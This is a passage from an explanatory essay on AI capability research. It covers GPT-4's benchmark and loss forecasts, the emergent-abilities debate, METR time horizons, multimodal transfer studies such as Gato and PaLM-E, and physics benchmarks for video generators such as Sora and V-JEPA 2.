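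Even allowing for all of this, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam. By Martínez's method, GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so GPT-4 gained 60 percentile points, which is less than the 80 that OpenAI's figures imply but still more than it gained on the LSAT.

### How OpenAI forecast the loss

OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's final loss with the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, fitted to much smaller models. The company didn't publish the values of a, b and c, and its chart scales computation so that GPT-4's equals 1, which hides the actual amount. Invented numbers can show how the method works.

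Suppose that three small models used 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ of GPT-4's computation and ended with losses of 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4, half as much. If the halving continues, two more hundredfold increases will lower it by 0.2 and then 0.1, which gives a forecast of 1.1 for the full model. This pattern fits the formula with a = 0.1, b = −0.15 and c = 1.0. For the third model, 0.1 × (10⁻⁴)^(−0.15) + 1.0 is about 1.4.

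Leaving out the constant c changes the forecast greatly. Someone who assumed that every hundredfold increase in computation cuts the loss by the same percentage would apply the last percentage cut, from 1.8 to 1.4, twice more and forecast a loss of 0.85. That is below the floor of 1.0, which no amount of computation can get under in this example. OpenAI's real fit was harder because measured losses contain some noise and a small error in c directly affects the forecast.

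A loss of 1.4 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 25% (e^−1.4), and 1.1 means about 33%. Engineers can use the loss to check whether an expensive training run is going well, but they can't tell from it whether the finished model will be able to do long division.

This is because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of getting that token right from 1% to 90%. This large improvement at sums would lower the average loss by only ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. A model could achieve the same reduction by becoming slightly better at placing commas, and the change would be too small to notice on a curve that falls by 0.3 over the same stretch.

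OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval came closer to predicting an ability. For each programming problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. The researchers took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the results over a group of problems, and fitted this formula:

−average[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

If the left side is 2.0 for a model with a thousandth of the computation, which means a typical pass rate of 14%, and k is 0.1, then the forecast for the full model is 2.0 × 1000^(−0.1), or about 1.0. The typical pass rate rises to 37%. (These numbers are invented too.)

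The method cannot handle a pass rate of zero, because zero has no logarithm. The researchers could therefore use only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. They could forecast how much better GPT-4 would be at tasks that small models already managed occasionally, but not how it would do at tasks that every small model had always failed.

### Emergent abilities

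*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), an influential paper from the summer before ChatGPT, examined tasks of that kind. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart, the score stays near the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs steeply after a threshold that nobody could have found by extending the flat part of the line.

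"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appeared only in larger models, including GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic. Some techniques also worked only in large models. For instance, asking models to write out their reasoning helped one family of models solve mathematics problems only once they had about 68 billion parameters.

Experts could misread a lack of progress on a language test, as happened with Word in Context. In this test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when shown one solved example, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later did clearly better than guessing. It had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

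If abilities really appear like this, the next model might gain almost any ability, and a reader in 2023 had some reason to take talk of sudden AGI seriously. But Wei and colleagues cautioned that the number of parameters at which an ability first appears isn't fixed, because better data or training could lower it.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, the score is roughly p^L. The table shows how the score changes as p rises gradually.

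| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens | Average number of wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

A researcher who set the models 100 questions with 20-token answers would probably record scores of about 0, 0, 1, 12, 36 and 82. The ability would seem to appear suddenly around the fourth model, even though the last column, which comes from the same models, falls steadily.

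Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As model size increased, scores on the longer answers jumped when only fully correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also set many more questions and found that even the smallest models, which had seemed to score zero, got a few right.

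Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in another way. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models give the right one a probability of 40%, 45%, 49% and 51%. The first three models get no credit and the fourth gets full marks. A score based on the probabilities would show a small improvement at each step.

In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gave full marks when the model ranked the correct multiple-choice option highest, and the other when its output matched the expected answer exactly. When researchers rescored LaMDA, a Google model family, using the probabilities it assigned to the answers, its jumps on the multiple-choice tests disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

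This is strong evidence that many of the jumps don't require anything sudden inside the model. It is less informative about whether anyone could have predicted them. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even while the scores were still near guessing, but they noted that this didn't let them predict the size at which the scores would rise. To forecast a jump from the smooth curve, someone has to know how fast p is growing for that task and how high it must get.

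The strict scoring rules also measure something people care about. A tax bill with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If a model's accuracy per token rises from 90% to 99%, a user may go from being able to rely on few of its answers to being able to rely on most of them, and will reasonably call that a jump.

Later work has left the dispute partly open. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the reply had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, accepts that finer scoring smooths out some jumps but lists evidence that others remain. For example, when copies of a model differ only in the random numbers they started from, their scores can fall into two groups, because some copies have learned a task and others haven't. The average over many copies then rises gradually with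 size, although individual copies don't improve gradually.

GPT-4's results give some support to both sides. OpenAI's successful forecast for HumanEval used a smooth measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. Taking the logarithm of p^L gives L × log p, which removes the sharp bend. But a smoother scoring rule would probably not have helped predict GPT-4's success on Hindsight Neglect, the test about judging a bet by its odds, because earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger.

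### GPT-4's place among later models

The benchmarks of 2023 can no longer rank the best models, because most of those models score close to the maximum. The American research organisation METR uses a measure with no fixed maximum, the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025) define it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. The tasks are mostly in software and research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the calculation in *METR Time Horizons*. METR times skilled people on the tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

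GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes in METR's first set of estimates. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces these estimates, gives 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, released a year earlier, so the horizon grew ninefold. The long-run trend since 2019, a doubling about every seven months, would have given a little more than a threefold increase. GPT-4 was therefore probably a jump by this measure as well, although METR's margin of error is wide. If GPT-4's horizon was 2.5 minutes, the bottom of METR's range, the increase was only about fourfold, which is close to the trend.

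METR (2026) lowered its estimate for GPT-4 to 3.5 minutes after revising its tasks that January. This is compatible with the exam results because exams consist mostly of short tasks. The multiple-choice half of the bar exam gives people six hours for 200 questions, less than two minutes for each. A model could do well on those questions and still fail at software work that takes a person 15 minutes.

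On the revised tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 320 minutes, about 90 times as long as GPT-4's. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, faster than over the whole period since 2019. These figures are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. But a 90-fold difference is far too large to be explained by that uncertainty, so GPT-4 was nowhere near the limit of what language models could do.

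Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, lasted 98 days, and the median lead for the models after GPT-4 was about seven weeks. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about 18 months before a competitor released a better model.

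The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that a long lead can mean that a model was far ahead or that its rivals were slow. Both were probably true in 2023, when several companies were only beginning to build products of this kind. The index doesn't cover models released before 2023, so it can't be used to separate the two explanations by measuring how far GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5.

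Short leads since then don't mean that progress has slowed. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129 on the index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in April 2026. Epoch AI also found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in each case on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time. GPT-5 surprised people less, perhaps partly because OpenAI had released several models between it and GPT-4.

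## Does progress in several media at once mean more than progress in one?

GPT-4 came out less than a year after DALL-E 2, and in between researchers presented Imagen Video, AudioLM and VALL-E. One argument that these advances were a step toward AGI rests on their breadth. If better text, images, video and sound had each required a separate discovery, it would be a strange coincidence for all of them to arrive within a year. It seems more likely that developers had found something general.

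Progress in several media at once may mean more than progress in one, because a transformer that predicts tokens can learn from text, pictures or recordings with few changes. Researchers used to build quite different systems for each. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) argued for going further and training a single network for every task, because this would need less hand-made design and could use more varied data. It also cited an old observation from neuroscience that columns of neurons in the cortex behave similarly whether they deal with vision, hearing or movement. Some people have concluded from this that one algorithm may be enough for intelligence. Nando de Freitas, a senior member of the group, soon claimed that the only remaining task was to scale such systems up.

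The rival explanation is that progress in the different media had common causes. Research groups working on text, images and sound all had access to the same network designs, the same kinds of chips, huge collections of web data and a lot of new investment. These would improve the models for each medium separately, even if no model learned anything about pictures from text.

Researchers at Meta measured how this works. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained separate models on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and computer code, and fitted the same formula to each:

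L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain however large both became. The exponent α, which describes how quickly loss falls as the network grows, was 0.37 for code, 0.31 for speech, 0.18 for text and 0.13 for images. Making a network ten times as large therefore removes 57% of the loss caused by limited size for code, 51% for speech, 34% for text and 26% for images. These networks shared no parameters, yet all of them improved. They did share a general method, which can produce any number of narrow models, so simultaneous progress would be expected even without a more general mind behind it.

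Transfer between media would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose researchers train two copies of a network on the same pictures and also train one of them on a large amount of text. If that copy does better with pictures, it has learned something from text that is useful outside text, which common causes alone don't predict.

Progress with text had already helped image generation in Imagen, whose pictures improved when Google used a larger text encoder. But the pictures couldn't improve the encoder in return, because Google didn't train it on them.

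### Models joined by text and models that share parameters

A system can also handle several media without any transfer. *Socratic Models* (2022) combines separately trained models by having them exchange text, with no further training. For example, a vision model might describe a video as "a cup near the edge of a table", and a language model could then answer a question about whether the cup will fall. Together the models can do something that neither could do alone, but both are unchanged, so neither has become more general.

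The language model also receives only the information in the description. If the vision model's description leaves out that the table is tilting, the language model can't take it into account. *Apollo* (2023) raises a related objection, that language may be a poor intermediary for tasks that don't involve it, such as those that combine music and images.

According to *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), Meta's Chameleon instead predicts text and image tokens in a single model, much as OpenAI's early experiment did in 2020. Training on pictures therefore changes the same network that writes text, so what the model learns from one medium can help or interfere with its performance in the other.

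Most models that process images fall between these approaches. According to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), developers usually connect a trained language model to a trained vision network with a small additional layer, then continue training on data that combines text and images.

If a system consists of separate models that exchange text, its breadth mainly shows how many models its developers connected. A single network that handles several media is better evidence of generality, but it isn't conclusive, since a large network might store unrelated skills side by side.

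### Gato's 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato, the subject of "A Generalist Agent", is a good test case because it was about as broad as a single network could be in May 2022. It had 1.2 billion parameters and learned 604 tasks, including captioning photographs, chatting, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Reed and colleagues turned words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into a single sequence for a transformer. Gato learned to predict text and actions but not images, so it could process images but not generate them.

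On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato got over half the score of the expert it had learned from, on a scale where random play scores zero. But training on many kinds of tasks didn't visibly help it at Atari. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. Since all of the specialist's training was on Atari, the comparison doesn't show that the other tasks made Gato worse at it.

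Reed and colleagues also tested transfer more directly with a 364-million-parameter version of the network. They left four tasks out of the training data, then gave the network a limited number of demonstrations of each. To isolate the effect of other media, they included one version pretrained only on text and images and another with no prior training.

| New task | What the network receives | Effect of earlier training on text and images alone |
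|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Numbers | None |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Numbers | Worse than no earlier training |
| Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world | Images | Better than no earlier training |
| Boxing on an Atari console | Images | No benefit, and starting from nothing seemed to work best |

Reed and colleagues suggested that experience with photographs helped in the 3D world because it looked natural enough, but not in Atari because its graphics looked too different. If so, the network had learned about things that look like photographs, which is useful but much narrower than a general ability to learn. But four tasks and a small network are too little evidence to be sure.

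Gato did better with a new task for the robot arm. After more training on demonstrations, it stacked a blue block on a green one in 60% of attempts, while a program that learned the task from scratch succeeded in 0.5%. But Gato's training had already included many examples of robots stacking red blocks on blue ones, so the result shows transfer from one robot task to another and doesn't show that text or photographs helped.

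Robotics researchers noticed the limited benefit at the time. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) says that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework", but also mentions the hypothesis that larger models and better problem formulation would bring significant gains.

### When media stop competing

In January 2023, Meta's researchers reported results that gave this hypothesis some support. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained networks on seven pairs of data types, such as speech with text and code with text. They compared each network with two others of the same size that had each learned from one type. Small networks often did worse when they had to learn both, which the researchers called competition. They described the combined loss with this formula:

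L(N, D₁, D₂) = [L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)]/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

The part in square brackets, divided by two, is the average loss of the separate networks. C is the most that learning the two types of data together can reduce the loss, and the last two terms are the penalty for learning both with limited parameters and data. (A, B, α and β have different values here than in the earlier formula.) If C is 0.10 and the penalty is 0.16, the combined network's loss is 0.06 higher than the average. If more parameters and data reduce the penalty to 0.04, its loss is 0.06 lower than the average.

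For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that the benefit would exceed the penalty at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a network with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, which did better than the separate networks. The competition was also visible during training. In one smaller network, the loss on speech stopped improving for about 15,000 steps while the average loss kept falling.

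The researchers correctly predicted real transfer. But speech is language in another form, so this may be one of the easiest cases, and they ran the full-scale test only on this pair. They also measured loss, which is a poor guide to particular abilities, as GPT-4's results showed.

*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a later study of 457 image-text models also found hints of a size beyond which the media begin to help each other. The paper criticises several studies for adding plain text to collections of captioned images. This changes both the share of captioned images and the total amount of data, so nobody can tell which change produced the result.

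### Robots and web data

PaLM-E, which Google presented in March 2023, showed a much larger effect on a recognisable ability. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) connected the language model PaLM to a vision network, which turns a picture into lists of numbers. PaLM receives these in the middle of a sentence as if they were words. PaLM-E then writes a plan for a robot, such as moving the orange block before picking up the green one beneath it, and other programs carry out the movements.

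In the clearest experiment, 12-billion-parameter versions planned how to grasp and stack blocks in a simulation. Driess and colleagues trained some versions only on that robot's data, and others also on a mixture that was over 90% web images and text, with the rest from robots. They compared these versions with SayCan, an earlier system whose language model receives only text, and gave SayCan perfect information about which actions were possible at each moment.

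| System | Robot examples per task | Grasping plans that succeeded | Stacking plans that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | None | 38.7% | 33.3% |
| PaLM-E, this robot's data only | 320 | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| PaLM-E, with the mixture | 320 | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| PaLM-E with a vision network designed for 3D scenes, this robot's data only | 320 | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| PaLM-E, this robot's data only | About 32,000 | 96.0% | 93.4% |
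| PaLM-E, with the mixture | About 32,000 | 97.5% | 95.2% |

With 320 robot examples, training on the mixture more than doubled the success rate, so PaLM-E clearly applied something it had learned from its other data. The experiment doesn't show how much came from web images and how much from other robots. With a hundred times as many examples, the gain shrank to less than two percentage points. The other data had mostly made up for a shortage of robot data, and a vision network better suited to the task did so at least as well.

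The extra training also damaged PaLM's language abilities. The 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E lost 87.3% of the original model's performance at generating language, while the largest version, with 562 billion parameters, lost only 3.9%. This agrees with Meta's finding that competition between media shrinks as networks grow. Since even the largest version got slightly worse, PaLM-E is evidence that web data can help robots, but not that training on pictures and robot data can improve a language model.

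### Do models of different media converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that separately trained networks are converging on the same internal description of reality, whether they learn from pictures or words. If so, progress in one medium would bring a model closer to what models of the other media are learning. That would strengthen the argument that progress in several media means more than progress in one.

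Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn which things tend to occur together. Under certain conditions, such a network arranges its internal lists of numbers so that the similarity of two items a and b, apart from a constant, equals

log[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If cats and sofas each appear in 1% of scenes, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10. When each event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, the ratio is the same in both media, so the networks learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions don't match so neatly. Huh and colleagues admitted that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

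Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, a vision network found the ten most similar images, and a language model did the same with the captions. The score is the average share of items that the two lists have in common, from 0 to 1. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16. The researchers left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement. They also acknowledged that developers could be making models more alike by favouring human-like systems and designs that suit the available chips.

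*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that the measurements can make larger networks look more alike by chance. Larger networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which inflates some similarity scores, and they have more layers to search for the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs of images and captions. After they corrected for it, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near one another, but not at matching distances.

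*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be one of the few other cars. Among millions, the vision network's closest match can be a car in the same position, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

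They also tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. Models that scored better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with the vision network, although the trend partly continued for simpler language tests. For sound, there was almost no trend, perhaps because the captions were so short. Longer captions improved the agreement between language and vision models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Both kinds of model seem to distinguish broad categories such as cars and dogs in similar ways, but to arrange the details within each category differently.

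Philosophers have also disputed the interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different media align, but says there is no good reason for the claim about an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that correlations between models don't establish what their internal numbers represent.

Even complete convergence would not prove transfer, because researchers trained these models separately, without using one to improve another. But the hypothesis does imply that transfer is possible, and that developers should be able to improve a language model by training it on pictures. Huh and colleagues cited GPT-4's results in support. Those results are weak evidence, because images made little difference to most of GPT-4's exam scores and OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained the model.

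### Does training on pictures improve language?

Experiments from 2026 tested this prediction more directly, and the benefits were lopsided. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) trained networks from scratch on 50 billion tokens of visual data and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text. With more text, the networks improved steadily on every visual understanding test and generated pictures that matched the prompts better.

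Better reading of the prompts could explain the second result, but the networks also improved at removing noise from pictures without any prompt. This suggests that training on text improved how they processed pictures. Training on image generation had roughly no effect on their other abilities.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) likewise reports that text improved image generation, while visual data had minimal effect on language. Unsurprisingly, training on both produced better answers to questions about pictures than training on text alone.

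*More Than Seeing* (2026) tests Huh and colleagues' prediction most directly, comparing otherwise matched training runs with and without the visual content. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks were nearly the same. The networks trained with pictures did better in coding, general understanding and common sense, so those gains must have been small or offset by losses in knowledge, mathematics or logic.

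Imagen showed in 2022 that better language models were a good reason to expect better pictures, but progress in image generation gave little reason to expect language models to reason better. Anyone who counted DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 as independent signs of approaching AGI would have exaggerated the evidence.

### Does generating pictures improve reasoning?

People often sketch a problem to solve it, so a model that can draw might reason better than one that only reads images. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) tested more than 30 models on seven kinds of reasoning to see whether generating images helps them understand. It reports that performance generally declined but improved on some kinds of task.

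The effect of learning to understand and generate images together seems to depend heavily on the network's design. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes networks that learn both skills. When the skills shared the same parameters, learning them together improved understanding but made generation worse. In a design with separate parameters for each medium, it improved generation but made understanding worse. If learning to generate images gave models a better general understanding of the world, the benefit shouldn't depend so much on how developers divide the parameters.

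Some results are positive. *Reversing the Flow* (2026) reports that a model can perceive an image better by generating another image as an intermediate step, without additional training. It also notes that further training on image generation often weakens a model's understanding, so a model may benefit from using its existing ability to generate images even when further training would be harmful.

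*Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) kept each model fixed and compared its answers with and without a helper picture it had generated. Both models that could read and generate images did better with their pictures, but on different tasks. Image generation therefore looks more like a tool for particular problems than a general improvement in reasoning.

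## Do video generators learn how the physical world works?

A video generator has to continue a scene, so it may need to learn how objects move, fall and break. OpenAI relied on this idea when it presented Sora in February 2024. Its *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called further scaling "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". On Sora's launch page, OpenAI said that understanding and simulating the real world would be an important milestone for achieving AGI.

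The report's evidence was sample videos. When the camera moved, people and scenery shifted as they would in three-dimensional space. Animals usually looked the same after walking out of view and back, and a painter's brushstrokes stayed on the canvas. If the caption mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated both the game's world and a player acting in it. OpenAI had not programmed any rules about space or objects and attributed these abilities purely to scale.

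OpenAI published no measurements of physical accuracy, however. It also admitted that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering, and that food didn't always change when someone ate it.

### LeCun's objection and his alternative

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected within days that a video generator only has to produce one of an enormous number of plausible videos. Predicting how a particular scene will continue is much harder, especially when the outcome depends on what someone does. A generator asked for a glass falling off a table can show it breaking, bouncing or landing on a carpet, but a robot about to nudge a real glass must predict which will happen.

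LeCun also thought that pixels were the wrong thing to predict. In a video of a tree in the wind, most of the pixels may belong to leaves, whose exact movements nobody can forecast. A model that generates the video must still use much of its capacity on them, while a robot walking past only needs to know that the tree will stay where it is. He does not object to learning from video itself. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models for robots, notes that he emphasises how people build internal models of the world through vision.

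LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene. Meta released V-JEPA 2, a version for video, in June 2025. During training, the computer cuts a clip into patches and hides many of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the lists for the hidden patches. The training target is

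L = average of |P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)|

Here x is the clip with patches hidden, m gives their positions, and y is the complete clip. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The loss compares lists of numbers, so the encoder can ignore the leaves if nothing about them is predictable. But the encoder could also make prediction trivial by giving every patch the same list. The slowly changing copy is meant to prevent this, because training never adjusts it directly to match the predictions.

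Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. This predictor also received the arm's movements, so it learned to predict how each movement would change the scene. To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal, tests many movements in the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The arm carries out that movement, and the program plans again from the new camera picture.

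Meta compared this system with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that Meta had adapted to the same kind of robot data. With V-JEPA 2, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 50%. With Cosmos, it never completed the task with either object. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes with Cosmos, even though Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many possibilities.

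This supports LeCun's claim that generating pixels is a wasteful way to plan. It is weaker evidence that Cosmos modelled the physical world less accurately, because a faster version could have tried more movements. Meta also ran the comparison itself, with few attempts at each task.

### Moving balls

Ordinary footage makes it hard to tell whether a video model has learned a physical law or is imitating similar clips from its training data. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty by training small video generators from scratch on simulated balls. The balls moved at constant speed, collided without losing energy, or fell while moving sideways. The generators were diffusion transformers, like Sora. They received the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. A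 program then measured the error in the balls' speeds.

A network with 310 million parameters learned from 3 million clips of constant motion. On new clips with sizes and speeds from the training range, its average error was 0.012. These predictions were nearly perfect, since the program's error on correct videos was 0.010. When the size or speed lay outside the training range, the network's error rose to 0.427, about 36 times as much.

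More data did not reliably help outside the training range. As the number of clips rose from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million, a medium-sized network's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A network with 456 million parameters did no better than one with 310 million. A person who understood that a freely rolling ball keeps its speed would have had no trouble with a slower ball.

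Kang and colleagues concluded that the networks were copying the closest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, for instance, a network might make a slow ball turn around. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, speed and shape. If all the red objects in the training data were balls, a network could turn a red square into a ball straight after the opening frames.

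The results were much better when familiar objects appeared in new combinations. In a second simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations. The researchers kept ten for testing. With the smallest training set, which covered six combinations, they judged 67% of the test videos physically implausible. With 60 combinations, the share fell to 10%. The number of clips also grew from 600,000 to 6 million, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

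Most everyday scenes are new combinations of familiar things, so a company with a huge collection of video could make a convincing generator that has learned no general laws. These experiments used tiny networks and simple worlds, and a much larger model trained on varied footage may behave differently. Still, they are a good reason not to conclude that a model understands physics from videos that resemble its training data.

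### Dominoes and a rubber duck

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, instead filmed real experiments, using 66 scenes that involved solid objects, fluids, light, heat or magnetism. Some had unusual outcomes, such as a row of falling dominoes interrupted by a rubber duck. They recorded each scene twice from three angles, giving 396 eight-second clips. Each generator received up to the first three seconds of a clip and had to generate the remaining five.

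Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares the generated continuation with the real one. One of its measures is the overlap between the areas where something moved:

overlap = area that moved in both videos / area that moved in either video

If each video has movement in 100 pixels and the two share 50 of those pixels, the overlap is 50/150, or a third. Other measures compare the timing of movement, the amount of movement and pixel colours. Even two recordings of the same experiment differ slightly, so the benchmark defines their similarity as a score of 100.

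The best of the eight systems tested, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. Sora scored 10.0, the lowest. All the systems made mistakes unrelated to picture quality. In a scene where a burning match is lowered into water, Runway's Gen-3 added a candle, which the match then lit. Google's Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating, probably because most of the pool tables in its training data were green. But results varied greatly between scenes, and VideoPoet could show paint smearing on glass quite accurately.

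Sora's videos were also the most realistic. When Motamed and colleagues asked Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out the generated clip from each pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, compared with 86.9% for one version of Lumiere. They found no significant correlation between realism and Physics-IQ score, but with only eight systems, a correlation weaker than about 0.7 would not have been significant, so there could still be a moderate one. Sora's results do show that a video can look real and still be a poor prediction.

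Part of Sora's low score had little to do with physics. It often cut to another shot even though the prompt asked for a fixed camera. It also received only one frame, which can't show how fast a ball is rolling. VideoPoet scored 20.3 when given only one frame.

A 2026 audit tried to remove such problems. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear or wrong prompts for 69 of the 198 test clips. In 59 clips, the benchmark also counted movement that wasn't part of the experiment. They corrected both, wrote prompts in the style each developer recommends, and gave every clip its own score:

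score = ¼ · (S/S′ + T/T′ + W/W′ + E′/E)

S is the overlap in where movement occurs, T in where and when it occurs, and W in where and how much occurs. E is the pixel error, and the symbols with a dash are the corresponding values for the second real recording. Each ratio is capped at 1. The table gives the averages, multiplied by 100, for six systems that start from one frame.

| System | Where | Where and when | Where and how much | Pixels | Overall |
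|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 52.7 | 21.4 | 35.7 | 29.6 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 47.1 | 26.9 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 51.1 | 20.5 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 40.4 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 37.3 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 14.8 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 38.6 | 16.4 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 25.3 |

All six were better at getting the location of movement right than its timing. A robot needs both to catch a ball. Scores had improved but were still far below the ceiling. With the original prompts and scoring, the best single-frame result in the first study was Gen-3's 22.8, while the highest in the audit was 42.8, from a single run of Sora 2 in October 2025, just after its release.

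Sora 2 did much worse in the later runs behind the table. With the old prompts, it scored only 15.7 overall in those runs, compared with 40.6 by the same measure in October. The later score was low largely because the model moved the camera, so better wording alone added almost 11 points. Rädsch and colleagues repeated the test in December and April and confirmed the decline, but did not explain it. A commercial service's score may therefore be a poor guide to the best version of the underlying model.

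The highest score so far on the original benchmark, 62.6, came from combining a video generator with LeCun's method. The researchers used V-JEPA 2 to evaluate possible continuations and guide the generator toward the more physically plausible ones. This suggests that predicting pixels and predicting summaries can complement each other, and that a generator can produce better physics than it usually does if something else helps select its output.

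### Puzzles for Veo 3

Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos, two of the senior researchers behind Physics-IQ, soon contributed to a more optimistic study, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the company's video generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, such as to outline objects, use tools or move a marker through a maze. They gave it no extra training and examined the eight-second video it produced. The researchers compared its success with how language models took on tasks that once needed separate programs.

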